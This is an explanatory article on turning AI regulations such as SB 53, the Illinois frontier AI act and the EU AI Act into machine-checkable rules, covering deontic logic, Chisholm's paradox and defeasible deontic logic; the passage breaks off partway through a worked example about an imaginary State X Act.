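# Turning AI policies into machine-checkable rules: what research on automated legal compliance shows

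## AI policies, norms and the aim of a common form

Legal informatics is the study of how to organise, store and process law with computers. One of its oldest projects is compliance checking, which means using recorded facts to work out which rules apply to a person or company and whether they have met them. A program can do this only if the rules are in a form it can process, which ordinary legal prose is not. Researchers have built small systems that do this for nationality law, pensions and holiday pay. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, is a harder case because its rules come from many documents.

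A company that trains a frontier model and sells it in the United States and Europe must read several state laws. California adopted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and New York enacted the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December (IAPP, *The new frontier*). SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026 (Center Forward, 2026). Illinois's governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026. The company must also read the European Union's AI Act, its accompanying code of practice, a growing number of technical standards, and the company's own published safety framework.

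Lawyers disagree about how much the three state AI safety laws differ. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats them as copies of one template, with closely matching definitions and thresholds. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call them part of a patchwork. Both descriptions are fair. A developer with a good checklist for California could reuse most of it in Illinois, but it would miss the annual audit by an independent third party, which only Illinois requires.

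A norm is a single rule that requires, permits or forbids an action, or that determines what something counts as in law. An instrument is any document that contains norms, such as a statute, a code of practice, a standard or a company framework. Policy normalisation means putting norms from different instruments into one common form, so that people or programs can compare them and check them together.

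### The instruments and their legal force

Legal force can vary widely within one regime, as it does in the EU. Micklitz and Sartor (2024), in *Compliance and Enforcement in the AIA through AI*, sort the norms of EU AI policy into layers. The binding requirements of the AI Act come first. Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, come second. These standards are voluntary, but a company that follows one is legally presumed to conform to the Act, and Micklitz and Sartor think this may make the standards binding in practice. If the standards arrive late or fall short, the Commission can issue "common specifications" in their place. Commission guidelines, codes of conduct and codes of practice come next, followed by the voluntary standards of industry bodies. A text can also move between layers. For example, the Commission may formally approve the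 code of practice for general-purpose AI, which would give it general validity across the EU.

AI developers write their own frameworks, choose their own risk thresholds and can change both. The Illinois bill, as summarized on LegiScan's *IL SB0315* page, requires large developers to create, implement, publish and annually update such a framework. Each company therefore writes much of the content of its own legal duty, and a public promise can gain legal weight without a change of wording once another legal instrument refers to it. This arrangement is deliberate. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk practices while giving public bodies the power to verify what the companies claim.

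| Instrument | Who issues it | Does it bind? | Who may change it | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State statute | State legislature and governor | Yes, for the developers it covers | The legislature; Congress could override it | In Illinois, the Attorney General alone |
| EU AI Act | European Parliament and Council | Yes | The EU legislature; the Commission on some points | National authorities and the Commission |
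| Harmonised standard | European standards bodies | No, but following it brings a presumption of conformity | The standards bodies | Nobody directly; it serves as a yardstick for the Act |
| EU code of practice | Drafters working under the Commission's AI Office | No, unless the Commission gives it general validity | The same process | The AI Office and AI Board monitor it |
| Company safety framework | The developer | Through any statute that requires the developer to implement it | The developer | The developer; the state, where a statute applies |

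The enforcement column matters in practice. In Illinois, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a first violation can cost up to $1 million and later ones up to $3 million. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audit duty starts a year later, so a correct list of Illinois norms would include that duty for mid-2028 but not for mid-2027.

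The top row may change. In June 2026, two House members released a draft bill that would displace state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes the draft as an attempt to make the California, New York and Illinois regime federal. If Congress passed such a bill, the issuer and enforcer could change while much of the wording stayed the same.

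### What norms do

An obligation requires conduct, such as publishing a framework. A prohibition rules out conduct; the AI Act, for instance, bans some kinds of AI system. A permission allows conduct, such as a developer keeping trade secrets out of a published report. Deontic logic, the logic of these three notions, defines them exactly.

Many other provisions are constitutive rules, which define a legal term or status. The bill text of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on the Illinois General Assembly's site defines "catastrophic risk" as, in part, a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's handling of a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. Nobody can violate a definition, but this one sets the scope of the duties to assess and reduce catastrophic risk, so a checker that gets the definition wrong will also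 get those duties wrong.

That definition also contains two different kinds of condition. A program can compare a number of casualties with 50, but it cannot determine whether a risk was "foreseeable" or "material" by looking the words up. Such words have open texture, meaning that the law has not settled in advance how they apply to every future case. Discretion is room that the law leaves for an official, a court or a regulated party to decide by judgement. Unlike open texture, which is a property of words, discretion can exist where the wording is clear. For example, "The Office may extend the deadline by up to 30 days" contains no vague term, but nobody can compute from it whether a particular developer will get the extension.

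Compliance checking is narrower than compliance. Micklitz and Sartor use "compliance" for everything that those under a legal duty do to try to abide by it, and "enforcement" for what others do to survey and monitor them. Either side can use a checking program to compare facts with rules, but the program does not carry out safety tests or decide whether to bring a case.

### Three levels of a common form

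People who propose to "harmonise" or "standardise" AI rules may mean any of three things. Suppose section 4(1) of an imaginary State X Act reads: "A large developer shall publish its safety framework before it releases a new model, unless the Office agrees to a delay."

| Level | What the instruments share | The clause at that level |
|---|---|---|
| Common layout | The way of marking parts, numbers and dates | Source: State X Act. Place: section 4(1). In force: January 1, 2027. Text: "A large developer shall publish …" |
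| Common vocabulary | The labels for actors, things and events | LARGE-DEVELOPER shall publish FRAMEWORK before RELEASE of NEW-MODEL, unless REGULATOR agrees to a delay |
| Common norms | The structure and force of each rule | Type: obligation. Who: a developer that section 2 counts as large. Act: publish the framework. Deadline: before release. Exception: the Office has agreed to a delay. Who decides the exception: the Office |

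At the first level, a common layout lets software find section 4(1), link to it and track its amendments. At the second, a common vocabulary lets a search for FRAMEWORK find every provision about safety frameworks, even when the instruments use different terms for them. A program can use a release date and a publication date to report a breach only at the third level. *Cracking the Code*, a primer for the OECD (Mohun and Roberts, 2020), makes a related distinction between machine-readable text, which a computer can process as structured data, and machine-consumable rules, which software can act on.

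Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. Imagine that Company Y's framework contains the sentence "We expect to publish our safety framework before we deploy a new model." Someone could tag this sentence and section 4(1) in the same format within minutes and still not know whether "deploy" and "release" are the same event. Company Y may count use by its own engineers as deployment, while State X may mean release to the public, so somebody has to read both definitions and decide. The distinction matters in actual law, since the Illinois framework duty extends to risks from the internal use of models.

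Suppose that they have done so and the two words match. The sentences share a layout and a vocabulary, and a crosswalk, a table that pairs related provisions of different instruments, would list them together. They are still different norms, because "shall" creates an obligation to the state, whereas "expect to" reports an intention. Also, only one of the sentences has an exception, which a regulator controls. A program that merged them because their nouns match would misstate either Company Y's intention as a legal duty or State X's legal duty as an intention.

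Real AI rules overlap mostly in vocabulary. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) lists transparency reports, risk assessments, governance frameworks and incident reporting among the common obligations of the Californian, New York and European rules. The list can help a compliance officer find the relevant provisions, but it doesn't establish that the same event triggers a report in all three places or that the deadlines match.

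### From the British Nationality Act to rules as code

In 1957 the American legal scholar Layman Allen proposed making statutes clearer by breaking them into elementary statements and marking the logical links between them. Ma and Wilson (2021), in *The Legislative Recipe*, describe his analysis of one section of the Uniform Sales Act on when a seller may rescind a sale. He divided it into six components and found eight possible readings, though courts tended to adopt one of them. He also worried about the word "unless". Section 4(1) above clearly requires the developer to publish before release if the Office has not agreed to a delay. But the word "unless" alone does not settle whether an agreed delay removes the duty or leaves the question to some other rule. Ma and Wilson object that Allen dealt only with uncertainties of syntax, which are often accidental, and not with uncertainties of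 meaning, which are often deliberate.

The next step was to make a statute run. In the summer of 1983 Fariba Sadri, then a student at Imperial College London, translated about 50 of the 73 pages of the British Nationality Act 1981 into logic in two months, with no expert legal help. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, described the result, which came to about 500 rules. They used the logic behind the programming language Prolog, in which each rule has one conclusion and a list of conditions. In simplified form, the first rule of the Act becomes:

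```
X becomes a British citizen on date D under section 1(1)
   if   X was born in the United Kingdom on D
   and  D is not earlier than January 1, 1983
   and  on D, a parent of X was a British citizen
        or was settled in the United Kingdom
```

To establish that a child called Peter is a citizen, the program works backwards. It finds a rule with that conclusion and turns each of the rule's conditions into a new question. It answers some questions from other rules, such as those that define "settled", and some by calculation, such as whether one date falls after another. It asks the user the rest: when and where Peter was born, and who his father is. The user can type "why" to see the reason for a question, or "how" to see the chain of rules behind an answer.

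The Act contains vague phrases such as "good character". The team's simplest treatment was to assume that such a phrase applied and qualify the answer, as in "Peter is a citizen if he is of good character". Where the Act let the Secretary of State substitute six years for twelve months in special circumstances, the team wrote one rule for the ordinary case and another that also required the minister to have decided on the substitution. They left out most of the provisions that consist mainly of ministerial discretion.

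Some provisions that looked simple were harder to encode. The Act presumes that a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom has a qualifying parent, unless someone shows otherwise. Prolog normally treats whatever it cannot prove as false, so a program would treat unknown parents as not qualifying, and the foundling would not get the citizenship the Act provides. The team avoided this by having the user answer the question about the parents. They also noted that if the parents were later found and did not qualify, the program would have to withdraw its conclusion, a possibility the Act did not provide for.

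Sergot and colleagues said they aimed only to apply rules mechanically to individual cases, not to simulate legal reasoning. Legal scholars have criticised what this leaves out. The research project COHUBICOL notes in its review of the program that the coded rules contain no case law, treat the Act as if it stood alone, and let the user settle vague concepts that only courts and tribunals can decide with authority. A system could address the last problem by marking "good character" as a human-decided term, a condition that an authorised person must judge because the system is not allowed to.

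The nationality program was also limited in a way that matters more for AI policy, because it dealt almost entirely with constitutive rules. These rules define who counts as a citizen, and nobody can violate them. Frontier AI instruments consist largely of duties that a developer can breach, so a checker needs a way to represent a breach and its consequences.

Later work on legislative documents had a more modest aim. Projects such as Akoma Ntoso, which grew out of a United Nations effort to strengthen the information systems of African parliaments, add tags to the text of laws so that institutions can search, link and exchange them. The tags mainly provide a common layout, in the sense used above. They automate the handling of documents, but people still apply the rules.

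The phrase "rules as code" comes from New Zealand. In 2018 a government team called Better Rules spent three weeks trying to code two statutes, the Rates Rebate Act and the Holidays Act. It brought together legislative drafters, policy specialists and software developers, who drew up concept models and decision trees before writing any code. According to Mohun and Roberts, the team found that coding legislation is feasible but difficult when the policy wasn't written with machines in mind. The rules-as-code movement's main proposal is therefore that governments draft an official coded version alongside the legal text, so that each agency and business no longer makes its own translation. NZ Digital Government's *What is Better Rules* (2020) lists the intended uses as simulating a policy, building it into business systems and publishing it as code.

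The idea spread quickly, but practice lagged behind. According to Service Innovation Lab's *Legislation as Code*, the New Zealanders had built a pension-eligibility demonstrator with counterparts in Israel and Uruguay by the end of 2018. In 2020, a Canadian team spent eight weeks on the rules for vacation pay. That year, Mohun and Roberts knew of no large-scale use in any government, and they judged the approach best suited to prescriptive rules that people apply repeatedly. People already disagreed about whether it should extend to rules that require human judgement.

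The rules on holiday pay and rate rebates also each have a single issuer, while frontier AI policy has several. New Zealand can publish an official coded version of the Holidays Act because it made the Act. Illinois could do the same for its statute and the EU for the AI Act, but neither could issue an official version of the other's rules, or declare that a term in a company's framework has the same meaning as in its own statute. Anyone who combines these instruments is interpreting texts issued by others. The combined version can help a developer find and check its duties, but it changes nobody's rights, duties or powers unless the body that issued each instrument adopts it.

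## The parts of a norm and how logic represents them

A program that checks duties needs each part of a duty as a separate piece of data. Article 52(1) of the EU AI Act is a short example. It concerns general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", a status that brings extra duties. A model gets this status if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the European Commission designates it. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training computation exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The provider of a model with such capabilities must notify the Commission within two weeks, according to the consolidated text of July 27, 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 52* page.

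| Part | In Article 52(1) | What goes wrong if a program omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Bearer | The provider of the model | The program may blame a company that merely uses the model |
| Modality (whether the norm requires, permits or forbids) | "shall", an obligation | A duty to notify looks the same as an option to notify |
| Action | Notify | The program does not know which event to look for in the records |
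| Object | The fact that the model meets the condition, with the information needed to demonstrate it, sent to the Commission | An email without evidence would pass |
| Condition | The model has high-impact capabilities, or the provider knows that it will | Every provider of a general-purpose model would have to notify |
| Exception | None in this paragraph | A blank could mean that there is no exception or that nobody looked for one |
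| Deadline | "without delay", and two weeks at most | No delay would ever count as a breach |
| Beneficiary | Not named; the Commission is the recipient | The program cannot tell whose interests the duty protects |
| Sanction | A possible fine under Article 101 | The program can report a breach but not what it might cost |

Article 52(2) does not belong in the exception row. It lets a provider argue that its model, despite its capabilities, poses no systemic risk, but the provider presents these arguments "with its notification". They can therefore change the model's classification without removing the duty to notify. A program that stored them as an exception would excuse a provider that didn't notify because it thought its model posed no systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 53* page does contain an exception, which frees providers of free and open-source models from drawing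 up technical documentation unless the model has systemic risk.

The two-week deadline is also harder to encode than it seems, because the period can start when the model meets the condition or when "it becomes known that it will be met". A developer planning a large training run may know this months ahead. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* tells providers to notify when they know they are developing such a model, which suggests that the earlier date applies. A program that stored only the day on which training crossed the threshold could accept a notification that was months late.

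Other provisions name a beneficiary. Article 50(1), reproduced in Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, requires providers to design certain systems so that people know they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious. A program that recorded only "inform" would leave out the people the provider must inform.

The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the maximum fine as 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission may impose a fine only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently, so a missed deadline is not enough by itself. Duties and sanctions can start at different times. Providers of the most advanced models had to comply from August 2, 2025, but the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later. A checker that ignored duties without an active sanction would have missed the duties in force during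 that year.

### Obligation, permission and prohibition as operators

Logicians have concentrated on the modality. McNamara and Prakken, in *Introduction*, trace deontic logic as an academic field to a 1951 paper by the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright. The best-known system that grew out of this work, standard deontic logic, puts an operator in front of a statement. If A stands for "the provider notifies the Commission", then O A means that A is obligatory, P A that it is permitted and F A that it is forbidden. With ¬ for "not", two equations link them:

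```
F A  =  O ¬A        A is forbidden when not doing A is obligatory
P A  =  ¬O ¬A       A is permitted when not doing A is not obligatory
```

One operator is therefore enough to define all three. Logicians usually explain O with "ideal worlds", possible situations in which everyone does everything they should. O A is true when A holds in all of them, and P A is true when A holds in at least one.

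A program cannot correctly translate every "shall" as the obligation operator O. Under Article 52(3) of the AI Act, if a provider's arguments fail, the Commission "shall reject" them and the model "shall be considered" to have systemic risk. The first "shall" creates a duty for the Commission, while the second is part of a constitutive rule because it determines the model's status. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (Lawniczak and Benzmüller, 2025) also notes that "shall" can serve to define, although it mostly introduces obligations in the Act.

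The formula O A also leaves out most of what the table above lists. The bearer appears only inside the atom, the smallest statement the logic treats as true or false. A program that stored only O A could not list all of a provider's duties, and it would need separate data to work out when A was due.

### Stated permission and silence

By the equations above, anything that is not forbidden is permitted. But a legal text may forbid an act, expressly permit it, or not mention it. Logicians call an express permission "strong" and the absence of a prohibition a "weak" permission.

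The difference between express permission and silence matters when comparing instruments. If a statute expressly lets developers remove trade secrets from a published safety framework, and a code of practice requires them to publish the framework in full, the two conflict. A developer could satisfy both by publishing everything, but it would have to give up an option that the statute grants. If the statute did not mention trade secrets, there would be no conflict. A program that recorded the statute's silence as P A would therefore report a false conflict, while recording the express permission as silence would cause it to miss a real one.

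The absence of a rule is even less informative in a database than in a text, because it may only mean that nobody has encoded the relevant section yet. A program therefore needs a separate value for "no rule found".

An express permission can also change a party's other duties. Article 53(4) allows providers to rely on codes of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. Providers that follow neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means" for the Commission to assess. If the Act merely didn't forbid using codes, a provider that followed one could not be sure that the Commission would accept it as a way to demonstrate compliance.

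The word "may" usually means that a party is free to act or not to act. The formula P A ("A is permitted") does not capture this alone, because standard deontic logic treats everything obligatory as permitted, so P A is true even when the party must do A. The option in Article 52(2) to present arguments therefore needs two formulas, P A and P ¬A.

### Results and states

Article 53(1)(a) requires providers to "draw up and keep up-to-date" a model's technical documentation. Drawing up the document is a result that the provider must reach once. Keeping it up to date is a state that the provider must maintain. Researchers in legal informatics call these achievement and maintenance obligations, and a program tests them differently:

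```
Result:   A is true at some time between the start and the deadline
State:    A is true at every time between the start and the end
```

Suppose a provider completes its documentation on March 1, changes the model substantially on June 1 and revises the document on September 1. Under a test for a result, the provider passes because the document exists. Under a test for a state, there is a gap from June to September, although a person may have to decide how soon after a change the document stops being "up-to-date". Article 53 contains both kinds of duty. Its rule on technical documentation includes "keep up-to-date", but Article 53(1)(d), which requires a public summary of the training content, does not. A crosswalk that filed both rules under "documentation" would hide this difference.

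The period can end with an event instead of a date. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, a provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative before it places a model on the EU market. However long it waits, the provider breaches this duty only if it places the model on the market before appointing one. A prohibition, which is usually a duty to maintain a state, can also end with an event. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, after a serious incident with a high-risk AI system, the provider may not alter the system in ways that could affect later study of the causes until it has informed the authorities.

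Encoders also have to decide whether a duty continues after its deadline. A provider that misses the two-week limit for notifying the Commission under Article 52(1) is in breach, but the Commission still needs the information. If the program deleted the duty at the deadline, its list of outstanding tasks would no longer include the notification.

### Powers

Under Article 52(4), the Commission "may designate" a model as presenting systemic risks. Representing this as a permission, P(designate), expresses only that the Commission breaks no rule by designating a model, and leaves out the effect of the designation. If the Commission designates an open-source model, the provider loses its exception in Article 53(2) and has to draw up technical documentation.

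The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld analysed such provisions in 1913. He called the ability to change someone's legal position by one's own act a "power", and the position of the person exposed to that change a "liability". He distinguished both from duties and from the freedom to act. Acting without permission is a breach, but an act done without the necessary power doesn't change anyone's legal position. If a national regulator, which lacks the power to designate models under Article 52(4), announced a designation anyway, it might break no rule, but the provider's duties would stay the same. A person can also have a power without permission to use it. For example, an employee who signs a contract against instructions may still bind the company.

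A program can represent the power to designate as a constitutive rule:

```
M counts as a model with systemic risk from date D
   if   the Commission designates M on date D under Article 52(4)
```

The program then takes the Commission's decision as a recorded fact and derives which duties follow. It doesn't predict or replace the decision.

Article 52(4) also empowers the Commission to amend the criteria for designation, which is a power to change the rules themselves. Lawniczak and Benzmüller classify both "may" and "is empowered to" as permissions. That classification fits the operators, but a checker built on it would need an extra mechanism to update its criteria after an amendment. Providers have powers too. Under Article 52(5), a provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months, and a properly reasoned request obliges the Commission to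 take it into account. A provider that asks earlier breaches no duty, but its request does not create that obligation.

### Chisholm's paradox

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm identified a problem with contrary-to-duty obligations, which are duties that arise when someone breaches another duty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains the problem with a promise. Suppose Ann promises to help a friend on Friday and will see the friend on Saturday in any case. She ought to keep her promise, and it ought to be that if she keeps it, she does not apologise for breaking it. If she doesn't keep it, she ought to apologise, and in fact she doesn't keep it.

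These four statements seem compatible. To put them into standard deontic logic, let k mean "Ann keeps her promise" and a mean "Ann apologises". The arrow → means "if … then" and ∧ means "and". The derivation uses two principles. Principle K lets us infer O B from O(A → B) and O A. Principle D rules out conflicting obligations: ¬(O A ∧ O ¬A).

| Line | Formula | Meaning | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
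| 1 | O k | Ann ought to keep her promise | Given |
| 2 | O(k → ¬a) | It ought to be that if she keeps it, she does not apologise | Given |
| 3 | ¬k → O a | If she does not keep it, she ought to apologise | Given |
| 4 | ¬k | She does not keep it | Given |
| 5 | O ¬a | She ought not to apologise | Lines 1 and 2, by K |
| 6 | O a | She ought to apologise | Lines 3 and 4 |
| 7 | O a ∧ O ¬a | She ought to apologise and ought not to | Lines 5 and 6 |
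| 8 | ¬(O a ∧ O ¬a) | Line 7 is false | Principle D |

Lines 7 and 8 contradict each other. In every ideal world Ann keeps her promise and has nothing to apologise for, so O ¬a remains true even after she breaks the promise. For O a to be true as well, she would have to apologise in those same worlds. A checker built on this logic could become useless after a single breach, because in classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, including "the developer has met all its duties".

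Three simple repairs fail. Dropping principle D removes the contradiction but leaves Ann with two opposed obligations, O a and O ¬a. Together they give O(a ∧ ¬a), and since any statement r follows from a ∧ ¬a, they also give O r, so everything becomes obligatory. Rewriting line 3 as O(¬k → a) makes the set consistent, but the new line already follows from O k, so it adds nothing, and it no longer produces a duty to apologise when Ann breaks her promise. Rewriting line 2 as k → O ¬a also avoids the contradiction, but O k and O a still combine into O(k ∧ a), so Ann ought both to keep her promise and to apologise for not keeping it.

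The AI Act contains duties of this type. Under Article 16, providers must ensure that high-risk systems, such as some used for hiring, meet the Act's requirements. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think a system does not meet them must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Lawniczak and Benzmüller put the two articles into Chisholm's form by adding that a provider whose system complies "must not" take corrective action, though they accept in a footnote that "need not" might be better. With "need not", the contradiction disappears, but standard deontic logic would still produce the odd duty both to have a compliant system and to correct its non-compliance. A checker therefore needs a logic that ties the second duty to the breach, as defeasible deontic logic does with ordered lists of duties.

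### Which logics the AI Act needs

Lawniczak and Benzmüller read the Act several times, looking for different features each time, and matched each feature with a type of logic.

| Feature | Example from the Act | Suitable logic |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation, prohibition, permission | "shall", "shall not", "may" | Standard deontic logic |
| Duties arising from breach | Correcting a non-compliant system | Dyadic deontic logic, which builds a condition into the operator and separates ideal from actual obligations |
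| Duties of particular actors | A provider's quality management system | Logics of agency, with an operator for "sees to it that" |
| Beliefs | A provider "considers" that its system does not comply | Epistemic logic |
| Time | An importer's checks before a system goes on the market | Temporal logic |
| Exceptions | Limited police use of live biometric identification | Non-monotonic logic, in which new facts can defeat a conclusion |
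| Vagueness | "to the extent to which" | Fuzzy logic, with degrees of truth from 0 to 1 |

The last rows of the table show that a logic can suit the grammar of a phrase better than its legal function. A court deciding whether a use of biometric identification was "strictly necessary" must eventually answer yes or no, so a truth value of 0.7 would not help it. The paper also counts "at a minimum" as vague, but in Article 53 the phrase introduces a list of required contents, and a program can check whether each item is there. Epistemic logic can represent what a provider believes, but a provider can "have reason to consider" its system non-compliant without believing it, so somebody has to judge whether the reasons were good enough.

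Many sentences in the Act combine several features, so a full encoding would have to combine the logics too. The paper tries this in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs. It expresses the different logics within one more general logic so that the same tools can work with all of them. One tool searches for proofs and another for counterexamples.

Among the simpler logics, standard deontic logic handled parts of Article 5, which lists prohibited AI practices. Dyadic deontic logic handled these as well as selected duties that arise when a rule is breached. In the Article 20 example, the tools derived a duty to inform the authorities about a non-compliant system. A further test checked whether the rules implied a duty to "kill everyone", as they would if they contained a contradiction. The tools found a counterexample, which showed that the rules did not imply this duty.

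Agency was much harder to represent. The counterexample tool found no model of a logic that combined time, duty and agency, probably because all of that logic's models are infinite. Two other versions added actors to dyadic deontic logic. The first, with a fixed operator for each type of actor, could represent duties arising from breach, but the tool found models with at most two possible worlds. Those duties were hard to represent in the second, more flexible version, and the tool found no model of it with more than one world. The experiments did not cover beliefs, time, exceptions or vagueness, so they left out the two-week deadline and the "becomes known" condition of Article 52(1).

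The published code also contains an error in its rule on social scoring, meaning the rating of people by their behaviour or character. The rule prohibits a system only if public authorities use it or someone uses it on their behalf. This condition was in the Commission's 2021 proposal but is absent from the final text of Article 5, which is quoted in the same appendix. The encoded rule would therefore not prohibit a private company's social scoring system. The proof tools correctly derived what followed from the formulas, but they cannot detect this kind of error, which only a person comparing the formulas with the Act could have noticed.

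## Exceptions, conflicts and breaches in defeasible deontic logic

A program that checks duties under a law such as the AI Act must handle exceptions and breaches without deriving contradictions. Researchers in legal compliance mostly use defeasible deontic logic for this. It adds obligations and permissions to a system of defeasible rules, whose conclusions hold unless a stronger applicable rule supports the opposite. Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter note in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) that most other deontic logics lack both defeasible rules and efficient software.

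### Facts, rules and rankings

*Explainability by design* (Cristani, Governatori and colleagues, 2025) defines a theory in this logic as a triple, D = (F, R, >). F contains the facts of the case, R contains the rules, and > is the superiority relation, a stated ranking of rules. If r > s, r prevails when both rules apply and their conclusions conflict. Each rule has a name, a list of conditions, a conclusion, and an arrow that shows the rule's type.

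| Type | Form | Effect when A holds |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | A → B | B follows without exception |
| Defeasible rule | A ⇒ B | B follows unless a rule for the opposite prevents it |
| Defeater | A ⇝ B | The rule can prevent the conclusion ¬B, but it cannot establish B |

Strict rules suit definitions, such as "a sale is a contract". Defeaters suit provisions that remove a conclusion without replacing it, such as one that exempts a shop's premium customers from a seven-day payment deadline without setting a new one.

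Lam and Hashmi (2017), in *Enabling Reasoning with LegalRuleML*, use the discount terms of a sample contract to show how rankings work:

```
r1: special_order     ⇒  ¬discount
r2: premium_customer  ⇒   discount
r3: promotion         ⇒  ¬discount

r3 > r2        r2 > r1
```

An ordinary customer who places a special order gets no discount, because only r1 applies. A premium customer who places the same order gets one, because r2 also applies and outranks r1. If the goods are in a promotion, r3 applies too and outranks r2, so the premium customer gets no discount. Adding the promotion clause later requires only r3 and its ranking above r2, with no changes to the other rules. *Legal Representation and Reasoning in Practice* (Batsakis, Baryannis and colleagues, 2018) points out that the Prolog program for the British Nationality Act wrote exceptions as negative conditions inside the rules, so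 a new exception could mean rewriting old rules.

A rule is applicable once the program has proved all its conditions. The program discards a rule when it has shown that at least one condition cannot be proved. It then marks each statement +∂ if the theory proves it and −∂ if the theory cannot prove it. A −∂ does not mean the opposite is true. For a customer with no special order, no premium status and no promotion, the program would mark both "discount" and "¬discount" with −∂, because no rule supports either.

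### When a theory proves an obligation

A letter on the arrow shows what kind of norm a rule produces. Cristani and colleagues use a traffic rule that forbids U-turns at traffic lights unless a sign permits them:

```
at_traffic_light  ⇒O  ¬u_turn
u_turn_sign       ⇒P   u_turn
```

The exception has to be a permission rule. If a coder wrote it as an obligation rule (⇒O) and ranked it above the ban, every driver who saw the sign would have to turn around, as Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012) observe in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*.

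In Cristani and colleagues' version, the theory proves that q is obligatory under two conditions:

```
+∂O q   if

(1)  some applicable defeasible rule r has the form  A ⇒O q,  and

(2)  for every obligation or permission rule s for ¬q, either
       (a)  the program discards s, or
       (b)  some applicable obligation rule t for q has  t > s.
```

For a duty to hold, an applicable rule must support it, and each applicable rule against it must be defeated by a stronger applicable rule. The supporting rule r and the defeating rule t may be different, so one provision can create the duty while another defeats a rule against it. The test for a permission is similar, except that only obligation rules can oppose it, because a permission to publish and a permission not to publish are compatible.

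In condition (2), permission rules appear among the opponents s but not among the defenders t, so a permission rule can block an obligation but cannot reinstate one. Suppose a developer must publish a document, but a stronger rule permits it not to, which removes the duty. An even stronger rule that permits publication does not restore the duty, because permission to publish does not oblige anyone to do so. Only a stronger rule that requires publication can restore it.

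Versions of the logic differ on a related case. Suppose one law requires publication, a privacy law forbids it, and a third rule, which outranks the privacy law, permits it. Under the 2012 conditions, the permission defeats the privacy law, so the developer must publish. Under the 2025 conditions, only an obligation rule can defeat the privacy law, so the developer may publish but does not have to. Lawyers could argue for either result, and a coder who does not know which version the software uses may get the wrong result.

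The logic also avoids the contradictions that made standard deontic logic unusable after a breach. Governatori and colleagues proved that no act can be both obligatory and forbidden, provided that the ranking contains no cycles and the facts do not already conflict. If a theory proved both, each applicable rule on either side would be weaker than some applicable rule on the other. Since the number of rules is finite, moving repeatedly from a rule to a stronger one would eventually lead back to an earlier rule, so the ranking would contain a cycle.

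### Breaches and reparation chains

A reparation chain is an ordered list of obligations in which each one after the first takes effect when the one before it is broken. In the rule x ⇒O a ⊗ b, the condition x makes a obligatory. If the theory proves both that a is obligatory and that a did not happen, b becomes obligatory too. A chain can include further obligations that take effect if b or a later obligation is broken.

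This resolves Chisholm's paradox, in which Ann breaks a promise and standard deontic logic concludes both that she ought to apologise and that she ought not to. With k for "Ann keeps her promise" and a for "Ann apologises", the theory is:

```
Fact:  ¬k
p1:      ⇒O  k ⊗ a
p2:  k   ⇒O  ¬a
```

Rule p1 has no conditions, so it makes k (Ann keeps her promise) obligatory. Since ¬k is a fact, the next item in the rule's chain, a (Ann apologises), also becomes obligatory. Rule p2 would forbid an apology, but it applies only if Ann keeps her promise, so the program discards it. Unlike in standard deontic logic, the duty to do k cannot satisfy that condition in place of the fact k. The theory still proves O k, so the program can report both the broken promise and the duty to apologise. It never combines the two duties into a single duty to keep the promise and apologise, because each obligation in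 this logic concerns one simple statement.

Coders also have to decide whether fulfilling a later duty makes up for breaching an earlier one. Governatori and colleagues give the example of a customer who must pay an invoice within seven days, or else pay 5% interest, or else 10%. A customer who ends up paying 10% interest has committed two breaches if the duties are coded as three separate rules. If they are coded as a single chain, the same customer has complied with the contract, though to a lesser degree than one who paid on time. The single chain may suit a contract that puts a price on late payment, but it would be wrong for a safety statute under which a developer can be fined even after correcting its mistake. A program for such a statute should report every breached duty in the chain.

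Overlapping chains create another problem. Cristani and colleagues translate the Italian law on homicide into two rules. One forbids causing death, and the next link in its chain is the basic punishment of at least 21 years. The other covers poisoning, with life imprisonment as the next link. In a poisoning case both rules apply, and as printed they produce both punishments, because in this logic only a statement and its negation conflict. A coder who wants life imprisonment to replace the basic sentence has to add a rule for that. The same would be true of an AI statute with an ordinary fine and a higher one for repeated violations.

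### A safety framework duty worked by hand

Suppose the imaginary State X Act now contains these provisions:

- A developer whose training run exceeds a set threshold counts as a large developer.
- A large developer that releases a model shall publish its safety framework. If it does not, it shall supply the missing text within 30 days.
- A large developer that releases a model shall not redact its framework. If it does, it shall supply the missing text within 30 days.
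- A developer may redact trade secrets, despite the previous provision.
- After a serious incident, a developer shall not redact its framework, even to protect trade secrets.

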